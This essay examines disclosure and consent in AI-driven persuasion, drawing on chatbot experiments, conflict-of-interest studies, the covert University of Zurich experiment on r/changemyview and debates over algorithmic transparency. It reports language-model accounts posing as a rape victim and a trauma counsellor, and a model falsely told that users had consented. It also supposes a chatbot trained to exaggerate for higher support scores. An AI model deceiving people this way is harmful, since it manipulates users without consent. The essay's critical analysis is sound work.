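Effort could matter because defaults work partly through inertia. A person who knows why a box is ticked still has to untick it, whereas the voter can resist an argument by not believing it. But unticking a box in an online experiment takes one click, so it seems more likely that participants didn't care enough to bother. If so, disclosure should have a larger effect when more money is at stake, but the little evidence available doesn't support this. In a 2018 experiment that Michaelsen singles out for its high stakes, the default gave away €8 of participants' €10 fee, and disclosing it had no significant effect. The drop from 62% to 50% occurred with only 50 cents at stake.

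The disclosures also differ in wording. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card was a warning, the pop-up read almost like a compliment, and some messages about defaults were requests for help. Bruns and colleagues suspect that such requests inflated the apparent benefit of disclosure. The gain was 0.23 standard deviations in their miscellaneous category, which includes several of these studies, and close to zero for nudges concerning health, the environment or helping others. Wording is therefore a good explanation for why disclosure sometimes seemed to strengthen nudges. A warning tone is a less certain explanation for why disclosure weakened the chatbots' influence, because the general warning about AI bias had less effect than the warnings about a hostile party.

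Together, these results suggest that disclosure weakens influence mainly when it gives people a new reason to doubt that the influencer is on their side. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and the charity experiment counts against it. A direct test would use the same neutrally worded disclosure for both kinds of influence. Researchers could tell all participants that the bus campaign wants their signature on a petition, then have a chatbot give some of them arguments for signing and show the others a form with "sign" already ticked.

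### Better judgement or undeserved distrust

Suppose the voter's support for the bus measure would rise by 12 points without a disclosure and by 6 with one. The smaller rise might mean that she has judged the campaign's case more carefully, or that she has stopped believing things that are true. We can't tell which from the size of the shift, and most of these experiments measured little else that would help.

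Any distrust of the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may well have been undeserved. The researchers used AI models to extract the chatbot's factual claims and check them against the web, and rated 95.7% of 12,681 claims as accurate. If a voter read 100 such claims, 96 of them true, and believed half regardless of their accuracy, she would have 48 true beliefs and 2 false ones. If a disclosure made her believe half as many, she would avoid one false belief but miss 24 true ones.

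This doesn't mean she should have moved the full 12 points, because true claims can still mislead if they all favour one side. The best response might be to believe that the exemption exists but remain undecided about the measure until she has heard the other side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whether they supported the policy, not which claims they believed, so their data can't distinguish a participant who responded this way from one who dismissed everything the chatbot told her.

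Experiments on mistaken beliefs come closer to measuring accuracy. Among DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants who strongly held the mistaken economic view, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the warning with the photograph. If the economists are right, the warning left people less accurate. The warning was also unreliable information about the chatbot, because Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. Similarly, participants whom Ballot and colleagues told the truth about the AI kept more of their belief in a conspiracy theory than participants who were deceived.

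But in both experiments the chatbot was trying to correct a mistake, so any resistance counted as a loss. If the chatbots had argued for rent control or for the conspiracy theories, the same distrust would have protected people.

To test whether disclosure improves people's judgement or only makes them more distrustful, researchers would need to vary whether the chatbot is right as well as whether they disclose its intent. Suppose that without disclosure the chatbot raises the share of participants who believe a true claim from 50% to 70%, and does the same for a false claim. If disclosure reduces both figures to 60%, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. If belief in the true claim stays near 70% while belief in the false one falls to 50%, disclosure has improved their judgement.

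## Consent to being influenced

Even if the campaign sends the voter a complete notice and every later message is accurate, she can object that nobody asked her, because being told about an influence is not the same as consenting to it. If a neighbour announces that he is taking her car for the afternoon, she knows about it but hasn't agreed to lend it.

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophy paper, competent adults can use consent to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. An act that violates no right needs no consent, so a friend can argue for the bus measure over dinner without asking first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which mainly concerns medicine, likewise ties the requirement to substantial intrusions. Examining a sensitive part of a patient's body without consent is a serious wrong, but a doctor may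 not need to ask before studying a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk. One text from a campaign is about as small an intrusion as a canvasser's knock. Weeks of messages that draw on a growing file about the voter's family intrude more, and the campaign should ask her before it starts.

### What valid consent requires

Valid consent is informed and voluntary, and comes from someone capable of making the decision. Patients and research participants can also withdraw it.

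Information matters mainly because it helps people understand what they are permitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor needn't explain an operation to a patient who specialises in it. A form that lists every serious risk can also be too long to understand. The notice drafted earlier tells the voter what the campaign wants and how it will use her replies. She probably understands each sentence, but she may not realise that a remark about her mother could shape a message three weeks later. Maya can understand that a program guesses which rule she is following and picks questions to test that guess. She is less likely to understand how a record of her mistakes could affect which maths class the school puts her in next year.

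The voter can refuse freely because the campaign can't punish her, but Maya can't, because her teacher assigned the quiz. Other cases fall between these. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* (Jacobs, 2019) describes Miriam, an imaginary 88-year-old whose pill bottle reminds her to take her medicine and can report to her family whether she did. She may let them see the reports because she relies on their care, even if she fears they will use the reports to move her to a nursing home. Her permission isn't entirely free, even though nobody has threatened her.

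The voter can stop the messages by texting STOP, but the campaign may keep her score and whatever it has inferred about her, so withdrawal should cover that record too. Failing to text STOP isn't consent. A patient who doesn't protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has consented by convention, but no such convention exists for texts from strangers. If the voter reads the notice and then answers the chatbot's question, she has at least agreed to the conversation.

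### Goal, method, attempt and model

People consent to an act under a particular description, so consent to one thing may not cover another. Jacobs wants users of persuasive technology to agree separately to its goal, its persuasive tools, the kinds of contact it will make and the company's use of their data. The table adapts this list to cover single attempts at persuasion and inferences as well as data, and adds a new case, an AI coach for smokers.

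| What the person permits | The smoker's coach | The campaign chatbot | Maya's tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Get me to quit by June. | Win my vote. | Teach me to add fractions. |
| The method | Be blunt, and remind me what I spend. | Send arguments that answer my worries. | Ask questions that expose my mistakes. |
| A single attempt | Text me tonight, before the party. | Tell me about the exemption for pensioners. | Ask me whether 2/5 is larger than 1/2. |
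| Being modelled | Record when I smoke and what stops me. | Record my worries and score my support. | Record the rules I seem to follow. |

Very few voters would ask a campaign to win their vote. A voter might agree to hear a campaign's arguments without agreeing that they should persuade her, and most political persuasion among people who respect each other works this way. Jacobs considers only technology whose goal the user shares, so Jacobs's account of consent fits a coach much better than a campaign.

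Asking permission for every attempt to influence someone would be tedious, and in Maya's case it would spoil the question. Consent to a method normally covers the attempts a person could expect from it. For an app that helps people drink less, Jacobs suggests asking whether the user agrees to track her drinking and receive at most five texts a day. The user could answer yes or no, or ask for more information.

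### A smoker who asked for pressure

Daniel, a hypothetical smoker who has failed to quit four times, asks the coach to put pressure on him and accept no excuses. In the third week he admits he smoked at a party. The coach's record shows that he responds best to messages about his daughter, so it writes, "Ella is seven. Do you want her to remember you coughing?" and Daniel is furious.

He asked for pressure because he expected to resist at moments like this, so his anger doesn't show that the coach lacked permission. People who hire strict trainers often curse them too. Cohen (2023) argues in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that an app for quitting smoking can use peer pressure or emotional appeals without manipulating anyone, because the user knows the app's purpose.

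But "pressure" is vague, and Daniel permitted only what he could reasonably have taken it to include. If he had told the coach that he wanted to quit for Ella's sake, the message reminds him of his own reason. If he had mentioned her only to explain why he was busy one evening, the coach has used a passing remark against him. And if the coach had invented a conversation in which Ella said she was frightened, his request could not reasonably be read as permitting that. The coach could have avoided most of this uncertainty by asking at the start whether it might bring up his family.

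Suppose Daniel now writes, "Never mention Ella again." He has withdrawn consent to one tactic but kept the goal. The coach should obey at once, even if no other tactic works as well. In medicine, a patient's refusal must likewise be respected even if they have repeatedly agreed before. If Daniel had permitted the earlier message, withdrawing consent now doesn't make that message wrong.

When Daniel says "Leave me alone" at midnight, the request is harder to interpret because it may be the kind of excuse he told the coach to reject. Jacobs admits that easy withdrawal can undermine persistence, but gives priority to voluntary use. Daniel could agree in advance that the coach may ask once whether he means it. If the coach kept arguing after he said yes, he would no longer be in charge of a program he adopted to control his smoking.

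Use of the record also needs limits. Cohen would let a company use data about a person's behaviour and inferences about his weak points only for the goal that person chose. Daniel's agreement with the coach wouldn't allow the company to use his guilt about his daughter to sell him life insurance.

### Approval after the fact

Six months later, Daniel has stopped smoking and says he is glad about the message. His approval is weaker support for the coach than it seems, because the message may have helped produce it. The problem is easier to see with the voter. If the bus campaign wins her over by frightening her about her mother, she may be grateful for the warning. But she might be just as grateful to the opposing campaign if it had reached her first and frightened her about pensioners losing their homes to the tax, so her gratitude can't show which campaign treated her properly.

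Daniel's approval is better evidence than hers because he wanted to quit before he met the coach. Maya's is better still, since she can check the answer for herself. Later approval is stronger evidence when the person can judge the result by a standard that didn't come from the influence. Even then, it shows that the influence did the person good or that they forgive it, and can't make up for permission that was missing at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers algorithms that could reliably predict which refused treatments patients would later have been glad to receive. Even with such algorithms, most of us would expect doctors to respect the refusal.

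A company that surveys its current users would miss people who left in anger. To learn whether its tactics are acceptable, it should ask the people it failed to influence.

Consent given beforehand is also weak because persuasive technology aims to change people, as Jacobs notes. Someone who agreed to it in January may no longer agree in June. Some experiences change a person's values so deeply that she can't know in advance what she is agreeing to. A year of daily conversation with a companion chatbot might be one of them, though quitting smoking probably isn't. The best remedy is to ask for her consent again from time to time, but not while trying to persuade her.

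### Children and compulsory lessons

In medical ethics, someone else may decide for a patient who can't decide for herself. For Maya that would usually be a parent, but the law requires her to attend school, her teacher chooses the program, and parents may have little say over homework software. A child's click on "I agree" isn't consent if she has to click it before she can do compulsory homework.

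So the case for the tutor has to rest instead on the school's duty to teach Maya, a method that lets her check the reasons for herself, and a teacher who answers to her parents for how it works. It would be more honest to tell her that she has to use the tutor, and to ask her consent only for things she can refuse, such as letting classmates see her skill bars.

Universities have had a similar debate about learning analytics, the use of records such as logins and quiz results to track how students are doing and, often, predict who will struggle. Much of the early writing borrowed its ethics from research on human subjects and relied on informed consent. Andrew Cormack, an adviser on regulation to British universities, objected in *A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics* (2016) that students who consent when they join a course have little control over their data three years later.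 Relying on consent may also leave out the students who would gain most from early help. Cormack proposes that the university be responsible for keeping the analysis safe and ask for students' consent when it offers them help based on the results.

By then she knows what the university is proposing, so her choice means more. The arrangement suits an offer of extra tutorials but not Maya's tutor, because every question it asks is an intervention based on the model. The arrangement also does not let students refuse to be modelled, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks modelling is itself an intrusion.

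### Unread terms and unforeseen inferences

Adults using commercial services have more freedom to refuse than Maya, but they seldom know what they are accepting. Jacobs borrows the legal scholar Paul Bernal's phrase "click-wrap consent" for scrolling past the terms and clicking OK. Such consent is close to meaningless. Jacobs's short questions would help with one app, but people with fifty apps would probably click through the questions too. Cohen recommends adding just enough friction to make people think before they adopt a persuasive system, and none when they leave.

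Cohen's main objection to relying on privacy notices is that reading them carefully doesn't help with inferences nobody could foresee. The voter may let the program use her replies to choose its messages, thinking only of what she writes. If she answers at 2 a.m. with many typing mistakes, the program could infer that she is tired and send its most frightening message then. It could also learn from people who shared more about themselves and apply the results to anyone who resembles them, so refusing to share her own data would give her little protection.

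Cohen criticised the draft EU AI Act, which left much manipulation of adults to existing laws on data protection and consumer rights. Those laws depend heavily on informing people and letting them refuse. Even the GDPR right not to be subject to certain automated decisions does not apply if the person consents. The final Act's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques addresses part of the criticism, but it applies only where significant harm is involved.

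Cohen wants the law to restrict AI that exploits weaknesses it has inferred in a particular person, instead of expecting that person to resist it. Dries Cuijpers of the Dutch consumer authority makes a similar point in the Rathenau Instituut's *What does manipulative AI mean for consumers?* He asks why we should permit techniques that work even on people who understand them, and then teach people to resist them. This argument is persuasive for techniques that no informed person would choose. But Daniel would choose some of the techniques Cuijpers questions, and Cohen rightly exempts systems that openly serve a goal the user has selected.

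### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States about inferences from their own conversations. Participants ran their chat histories through a tool that listed what a language model could conclude about them and showed the messages behind each conclusion. They rated 215 inferences. Participants picked about half of these themselves, and the tool picked the rest because they were especially sensitive.

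Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Among inferences that participants found intrusive, comfort averaged 3.17 for those they expected but only 1.74 for those that surprised them. This supports Cohen's objection, because people can hardly have consented to an inference they didn't know was possible.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. The questions tied each recipient to one purpose, so we can't tell whether participants objected to who received the inference or to what it was used for. One participant was still comfortable with the platform, having "consented and signed away that violation", although valid consent should mean that there was no violation.

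Participants judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of these. Other inferences were wrong because the tool had misread why someone wrote a message. For example, it listed acting as an interest of a participant who had only been brainstorming for a course. People seem to think that making a request gives the system permission to answer it, but not to build a profile from it.

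Monteiro and colleagues conclude that users need different controls at different times. Users should be able to accept or reject an inference when the system draws it, and later to correct it, restrict its use or let it expire. They should also approve each recipient and purpose before the inference leaves the platform. Participants asked for this kind of control, but it would require many decisions, which people might make as carelessly as they accept terms of service.

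The sample was small, fairly young and familiar with AI. People willing to put their chat histories through a research tool may also be unusually relaxed about privacy. The tool showed what a language model could infer, not what ChatGPT had inferred or used. Participants might have been less curious and more upset if the inferences had already affected them.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

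On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue there. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the researchers found the AI three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's views.

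Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To personalise comments, another model inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told this model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, though the users had done neither.

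Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They called the setting ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. They said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but thought the subject important enough to justify breaking it.

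The point about the setting is serious, because these users had asked people to try to change their minds and the voter had not. But they had asked for arguments on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI. They had not agreed to invented stories of abuse, or to a profile based on their old posts. In *META*, the post that told users about the experiment, the CMV Mod Team (2025) objected that the AI had targeted them "in personal ways that they did not sign up for". The moderators also described the forum as a human space and said the experiment had harmed the community as well as individuals.

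The moderators were less convincing when they said the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum. A copy can't show whether a real person changes her mind in a live discussion. Some experiments therefore need real conversations, but it doesn't follow that they need people who haven't consented.

In the Horizons interview, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may go without prior consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell participants as soon as possible what they did and why, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably broke the condition about risk. The researchers also needed the moderators' permission, much as they would need a school's permission before experimenting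 on its pupils. The moderators heard about the study only afterwards, and they, rather than the researchers, told the users.

The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later warned the lead researcher, but it also called the risks minimal and defended publication. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

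Researchers who rely on deception commonly debrief participants afterwards. *Informed consent*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, says that debriefing generally includes explaining what happened, repairing any harm and obtaining consent after the fact. A Reddit user persuaded by the story of an invented survivor could then withdraw her data, but she couldn't simply undo her change of mind. If she still held the new opinion, she might even approve of the experiment because of it.

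The researchers could have asked for more general consent. With the moderators' agreement, they could have announced that AI would write some comments under invented identities over the next few months, and invited users to sign up without telling them which comments these were. Participants would have been more suspicious than usual, so the results would have been less realistic. The moderators say they would have declined the actual study, and they might have declined this one too, in which case the researchers would have had to recruit elsewhere.

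## How disclosure can itself persuade

People consent on the basis of what others tell them, and those others usually hope for a particular answer. Suppose the bus campaign writes six truthful versions of its notice to voters and tests which one wins the most support. The winning version begins, "We want to be completely honest with you." It tells the voter that a campaign is trying to persuade her, but it may also make her like the campaign more, which is why the campaign chose it.

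### Candour that earns trust

Men with early prostate cancer can often choose between surgery and radiation. Some of the surgeons who diagnose them admit to a bias towards surgery. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) analysed more than 250 such consultations at American veterans' hospitals. Of the patients whose surgeons admitted the bias, 71% chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others.

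Surgeons who admit a bias may also argue harder for surgery, so the researchers ran an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play a surgeon. Surgery was chosen by 74% of the men who heard the surgeon admit a bias, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The men who heard the admission also trusted the surgeon's expertise more. That isn't surprising, because the actor also said that surgeons know more about surgery than about radiation, which signals expertise as well as warning of bias.

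Disclosure can work the same way in sponsored blog posts. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers trusted a blogger's expertise more, and found the post more persuasive, when it disclosed that a company had paid for it. The effect shrank when the researchers got readers to think about the disclosure. Fewer than half of the readers shown the disclosure could recall it afterwards, so many probably took it as a sign of professional standing without considering how the payment might have influenced the post.

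Disclosures about real doctors' finances have had small and inconsistent effects on trust. Managed Care's *Physician disclosure strengthens patients' trust* describes letters that told patients in Boston and Los Angeles how their doctors were paid. Nearly a quarter of those who remembered a letter said it had increased their trust. But Stanford FSI's *An unintended consequence of Open Payments database* reports that a public register of drug-company payments was associated with a 2.7% fall in people's trust in their own doctors, including among people who didn't know whether their doctors had taken any money. When the Cleveland Clinic wrote to randomly chosen patients about their doctors' income from industry, those patients were more likely to know about it, but their trust didn't measurably change.

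*The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) describes two effects of disclosure. It can reduce trust in an adviser, or it can signal that the adviser puts the other person first. A doctor who says she would earn a fee for enrolling a patient in a drug trial, and then advises against it, gives the patient a good reason to trust her. The bus campaign can't send that signal because it never argues against its own measure. Its honesty about its aim is also poor evidence that the exemption covers the voter's mother. The users who trusted TalkTuner's chatbot more when its display described them correctly made a similarly weak inference.

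Candour doesn't always pay, however. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, disclosing the aim cost the sponsor goodwill as well as influence.

### What disclosure does to the adviser

Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person disclosing. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which students guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one briefly from a distance. Other students, who had examined the jars closely, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones, and told only some of the guessers that their adviser was paid for high guesses. Cain's dissertation gives the results. The jars held $18.16 on average.

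| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guesses | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

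Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. The guessers moved further from the advice, but not far enough to make up for it. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out. Individual guesses were further off than without disclosure.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which is called moral licensing. Or they may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice.

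The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on the people they advise. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported similar behaviour among advisers on house prices. Sah repeated the main study in 2019 and again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no effect on recipients' estimates. With both studies combined, however, disclosure left recipients worse off financially.

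Other experiments have found the opposite, or no effect. In one experiment on financial advice, advisers didn't exaggerate more after disclosure, and the disclosure hurt the advisers rather than their clients. Moral licensing in general also looks weaker once psychologists account for unpublished studies.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. For example, some advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. Real advisers can usually tell themselves and others that they believed what they said. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he ran the original experiments, but the point is good. It suggests that disclosure works best when someone can check the advice, as Maya can check a sum.

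The experiments in *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) partly reconcile the results. Disclosure could help people who knew nearly as much as their advisers, but it could harm those who knew much less. It could also harm people whose adviser gave sound advice despite a conflict of interest, because they discounted the advice.

Disclosure could relieve the guilt of the staff who write a campaign chatbot's instructions, and they might then allow themselves more aggressive messages. We have no reason to think the chatbot itself feels guilt, but training could still lead it to exaggerate. If a developer rewards the chatbot for raising support scores, and voters who have read a notice discount its claims, training may favour stronger claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment couldn't detect this, because their chatbot had no information about what participants had read.

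### Pressure to do what the adviser wants

A person can distrust advice and still feel obliged to follow it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) paired up 240 people in Pittsburgh for *The Burden of Disclosure*. One person in each pair advised the other which of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. But some advisers would get a roll of their own only if their partner chose die B.

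When advisers with a conflict of interest kept quiet about it, 42% of their partners chose the worse die. When the advisers disclosed it, 76% did. Among people whose adviser had recommended the worse die, those who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser, so the disclosure in effect became a request for a favour.

People may also worry that refusing advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) tested this partly on a ferry, where a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Only 8% took the ticket when he made no recommendation, compared with 20% when he recommended it and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it. The fear of signalling distrust persisted when the law required the disclosure, so an adviser can't remove the pressure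 by explaining that disclosure is compulsory.

Most of this evidence comes from face-to-face encounters with little at stake. A voter can ignore a program's text without embarrassing anyone, so she probably feels less pressure than she would in person. But a lonely user could feel more pressure if a companion chatbot truthfully said that its developer would withdraw it unless enough people subscribed. The user would learn about a commercial interest and hear a plea to subscribe at the same time.

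### "But you are free to refuse"

Reminding people that they can refuse may make them more likely to agree. Guéguen and Pascual (2000), in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, had assistants ask people for money and add that they were free to accept or refuse. Researchers have since tried the phrase with many other requests. *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* combines 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and finds that the phrase raises compliance by 0.44 standard deviations. If half of people would agree to a plain request, an effect of that size means about two-thirds would agree when the phrase is added.

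The true effect may be smaller, since only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias. The phrase worked better in person than in other settings. It may work because people feel less pressure, which makes reactance less likely.

This complicates the campaign's notice that the voter can text STOP. She needs to know this, but it may also make her more willing to keep talking. The campaign should still tell her, because the statement is true and lets her leave. She would have a complaint if the campaign kept texting after she replied STOP, or if it repeated the reminder just before every request because that raised its success rate. Maya's tutor can't honestly use the phrase for a quiz her teacher has made compulsory.

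### Labels people live up to

Showing people an inference about themselves can change them. In 2016 the marketing researchers Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek reported four studies of advertisements that people believed a company had chosen for them based on their online behaviour. Such an advertisement implies a label for the person who sees it. Someone who sees one for an environmentally friendly product, for example, may conclude that the company thinks she cares about the environment. Participants came to think the label described them better, which made them more willing to buy the product. This happened only when the label was plausibly connected to their past behaviour.

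Carrella and colleagues tested pop-ups that told people an advertisement suited them. If anything, the pop-ups made the advertisement slightly less persuasive, which seems to count against the idea that disclosure can itself persuade. But the pop-ups didn't say what the advertiser had inferred, so they gave people no trait to live up to. A direct test would show everyone the same tailored message and vary whether the disclosure names a trait. It would also need to include false traits, because an accurate label might only remind people of something they already believed about themselves.

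The campaign could use the WHY button to persuade the voter by answering, "We sent you this because you are someone who stands up for pensioners." She had only mentioned her mother, but the description flatters her and gives her something to live up to by voting Yes. The answer drafted earlier avoids this by repeating what she wrote without describing her character.

Open learner models carry the same risk. The children who argued with CALMsystem's chatbot moved their self-assessments closer to the program's, and this change could reflect learning, labelling or both. Flattering labels are more worrying, since the students in Britland's experiment left the model's flattering error uncorrected. An entry such as "got this question wrong by adding the bottoms" seems safer than "weak at fractions", because Maya can check it against her answer, whereas the label might influence the kind of pupil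 she becomes.

### Disclosures that direct attention elsewhere

A company can also disclose something true to keep people from asking about something else. In a 2023 article on algorithmic transparency, Wang warns that companies can use transparency to soothe the public and regulators. Wang cites projects in which Google and Facebook made some of their algorithms easier to explain, but which Wang thinks did little to address manipulation.

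Very broad disclosures can have a similar result. Cain quotes a notice in which the broker Charles Schwab warned that the firm, its staff or its consultants "may have" positions in the companies it discussed. The wording covers almost every possibility, so a client learns nothing from it about the recommendation in front of her.

The bus campaign could display a large AI label and list everything the chatbot remembers about the voter, without ever mentioning that its largest donor is the bus company. Such labels have usually left a chatbot's influence intact, so the campaign would lose little by displaying one. The voter might then think the campaign had been unusually open.

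This worry rests more on such cases than on experiments. To test it, researchers could give some voters the label and the list, give others neither, and compare how often each group asked who was paying for the messages. If the partial disclosure made people less likely to ask, it would have done harm even though everything in it was true.

### The dispute over credit scores

Wang made a more radical argument in 2022, that even accurate and complete transparency can be manipulative. Wang's example was the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan. Anyone can find out what kinds of data the score uses, such as payment history.

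As Klenk reconstructs the argument, borrowers who learn the criteria try to meet them. They gradually come to see the criteria as natural and necessary standards of responsible behaviour and stop asking whether the score is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders gain customers who pay interest and seldom default. Wang concludes that when one side has much more power than the other, such transparency can exploit people's weaknesses for the benefit of the powerful.

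Ulrik Franke replied that one can accept this account of how the criteria spread and still not think it bad. He borrowed a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who called an act "in equilibrium" if a person would want to do it just as much after learning what caused her to want it. Suppose a borrower buys a sofa on credit because she has read that the debt won't hurt her score. If she learns that the scoring rules suit lenders because lenders earn interest on such purchases, she may decide to pay cash. But if she pays her bills on time because of the score, and learns that lenders want this in order to stay in business, she may be happy to continue. Franke thinks people should worry about transparency to the extent that it leads them to do things that are not in equilibrium. He adds that nobody can examine the causes of everything they do.

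Wang answered that this makes a political question too personal. Individuals needn't examine every belief, but a democracy needs citizens who can do so when they want to, and society has a duty to build systems that preserve this ability. An unjust system remains unjust even if the people in it are content, as some defenders of slavery claimed slaves were.

Klenk agrees with Wang that transparency can manipulate, but disagrees about why. Following norms is a normal human trait, and it is hard to see why it should count as a weakness. If the score is unfair, the fault lies with the score, and borrowers would hardly be better off if lenders kept the criteria secret. On the indifference account described earlier, whether an explanation of the score is manipulative depends on why FICO chose it. A video would be manipulative if FICO chose it only to make borrowers like the company, but not if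 FICO chose it because it helps them understand the score.

In a later exchange, Franke warned that protecting people from manipulative transparency could mean promoting what their "higher selves" would want, which authoritarian governments like to claim they know. Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replied that asking companies to reveal reasons doesn't tell anyone what to want. Calling an explanation manipulative also leaves open whether it is permissible, so a regulator would need a further argument to ban it.

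Klenk is right that secrecy would be worse for most borrowers, but one of Klenk's arguments against Wang seems hasty. Klenk says that if transparency discourages people from replacing an unfair system, it merely fails to benefit them, because they are no worse off than before. But if borrowers would otherwise have won a fairer score, the disclosure has deprived them of it. Whether this has ever happened is an empirical question, and Klenk calls the answer entirely unclear. Franke's test helps with individual decisions, but a borrower can't apply it to doubts the disclosure kept her from having.

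### A mastery bar set slightly low

Suppose that after her wrong answer Maya adds two pairs of fractions correctly. With the numbers used earlier, the tutor's estimate that she has learned the skill is now 0.90. One more right answer would take it past 0.95, the mark for mastery. Her designers think most pupils stop practising too soon. They could show her one of these bars:

- **Honest:** The bar is 90% full, which matches the tutor's best estimate.
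- **Shaded:** The designers think pupils guess the right answer about 20% of the time, but 30% is also defensible. They use 30% for the display because it keeps pupils practising. The bar is 81% full, and Maya will need two more right answers instead of one.
- **False:** The bar is 60% full, and no reasonable assumption supports that figure.

An accurate progress bar may still persuade a pupil to practise, since pupils like to fill their bars. If the designers chose the bar because it shows her how far she has to go, she has no complaint. If they would have used any display that kept her clicking, their motive is worse, but she still has accurate information.

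The shaded bar is harder to judge because the designers could defend its figure if challenged. But Maya takes the bar to show the tutor's estimate of her, and the actual estimate is 90%. The tutor also uses that estimate to choose her exercises, so the display fails the faithfulness test. The extra exercise may well do her good, but that doesn't settle whether the designers have manipulated her, because on Klenk's account manipulation can benefit the person manipulated.

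We can apply Nozick's test by considering what Maya would say if she found out about the shading. She might say that she would have done another exercise anyway if someone had explained why it was worth doing. In that case the designers didn't need to shade the bar. They could leave it at 90%, raise the mastery mark from 95% to 99%, and tell pupils, "We want one more right answer to be sure." With Maya's numbers, this would require the same two answers as the shaded bar. If she says instead that she would have stopped, the shading worked only because she didn't know about it.

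The false bar is a lie, and a good purpose doesn't change that. It could also backfire if Maya decides she is bad at fractions and gives up. Both the shaded and the false bar would mislead her teacher, who might use the same record to decide which class she joins next year. A pupil who discovers one misleading bar has reason to doubt all the others, including the accurate ones.

### Does every disclosure need another?

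If a disclosure can persuade, perhaps the discloser should disclose that too. The campaign would then have to explain why it sent its notice, why it gave that explanation, and so on without end.

A campaign can usually disclose the persuasive intent of its messages, and of the disclosure itself, in one statement, such as "Everything we send you, including this notice, is meant to help win your vote." Influence can be legitimate without the person knowing every purpose behind a message, as long as the message doesn't rely on her false assumptions. For example, a voter loses nothing if the campaign doesn't tell her that it sent a plain notice because the law requires it.

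The objection has more force against the notice that the campaign picked by testing six versions. The voter would wrongly assume that the campaign chose the wording to inform her. A further sentence saying "we chose this wording because it raised support" would correct her, but the campaign could test that sentence too and keep it only if readers liked its frankness. More sentences won't solve this problem as long as the campaign chooses all of them for their effect. Someone else has to choose the words or check why the campaign chose them.

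### Testing the remedies

A regulator could write one plain notice for every campaign, so that nobody could tune the wording to win votes. But a disclosure with fixed wording can still put pressure on people. Sah and colleagues' advisers in Pittsburgh copied a set statement word for word, and that statement raised the choice of the worse die to 76%.

Better wording may not help people correct for a bias either. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Each student read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, came from someone who wanted a low answer, was random, or came from a source that might have wanted to sway them. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and which warning they read made no significant difference.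 The experiment would have been more informative with a group that received no warning.

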